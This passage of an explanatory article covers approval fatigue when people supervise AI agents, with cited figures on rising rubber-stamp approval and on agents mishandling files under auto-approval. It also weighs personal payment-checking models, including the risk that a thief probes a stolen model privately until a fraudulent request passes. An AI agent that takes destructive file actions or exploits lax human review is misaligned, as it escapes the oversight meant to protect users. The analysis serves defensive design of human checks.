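People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of these commands are probably safe. But testers in the experiment with planted commands rejected about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users examine some requests more carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes.

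Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but other evidence points the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

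*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

Buterin's $100 exemption should reduce fatigue by removing requests about small payments. A wallet could also ask the user to approve a whole plan, such as a plan to pay for a survey, a solicitor and a deposit, instead of each payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as one way to interrupt people less. To check whether users still pay attention, a wallet could occasionally show an obviously wrong fake payment and block it if they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test for people who supervise AI agents in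 finance.

### What a personal model costs

A personal model needs the user's emails, chats and payment history, so a developer has to combine records usually spread across a bank, an email provider and a phone. Someone who stole the model could also test fraudulent requests on it in private until one passed. Buterin keeps his files and models on his own computer partly because he doesn't want remote companies to hold his private data. This protects him from those companies, but it also means a thief has to break into only one machine.

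Running a model at home also limits its size. On a laptop with a high-end Nvidia graphics card, Buterin's 35-billion-parameter model produced 90 tokens a second, so a 200-token verdict on a payment would take a little over two seconds. A 122-billion-parameter model didn't fit on that laptop and produced only about 20 tokens a second on his other machines. For people who can't afford such hardware, he suggests sharing a computer with friends, but that could put several people's records in one place. The newsletter *Conversations-32* roughly estimates that a local replacement for a $2,400-a-year AI subscription would need $250,000 of hardware. A payment check needs far less, but fine-tuning adds to the cost of running a model, and users have to repeat it when they switch to a newer base model.

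A personal check may also discourage people from changing their habits. If familiar payments go through immediately and unfamiliar ones lead to questions and delays, a user may put off supporting a new cause or trying a new supplier. The model then records more of the old habits. Buterin's slow override has the same effect, because people with unusual but genuine plans have to use it most. Researchers don't seem to have measured how strong this effect is.

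A wallet could reduce the pressure by letting users announce changes in advance, such as buying a house in the spring. The fake bank caller would tell the victim to make such an announcement, so the wallet should ignore any announcement less than about a week old. A house buyer can usually plan that far ahead, but announcements won't help a parent who has to pay a foreign hospital tonight.
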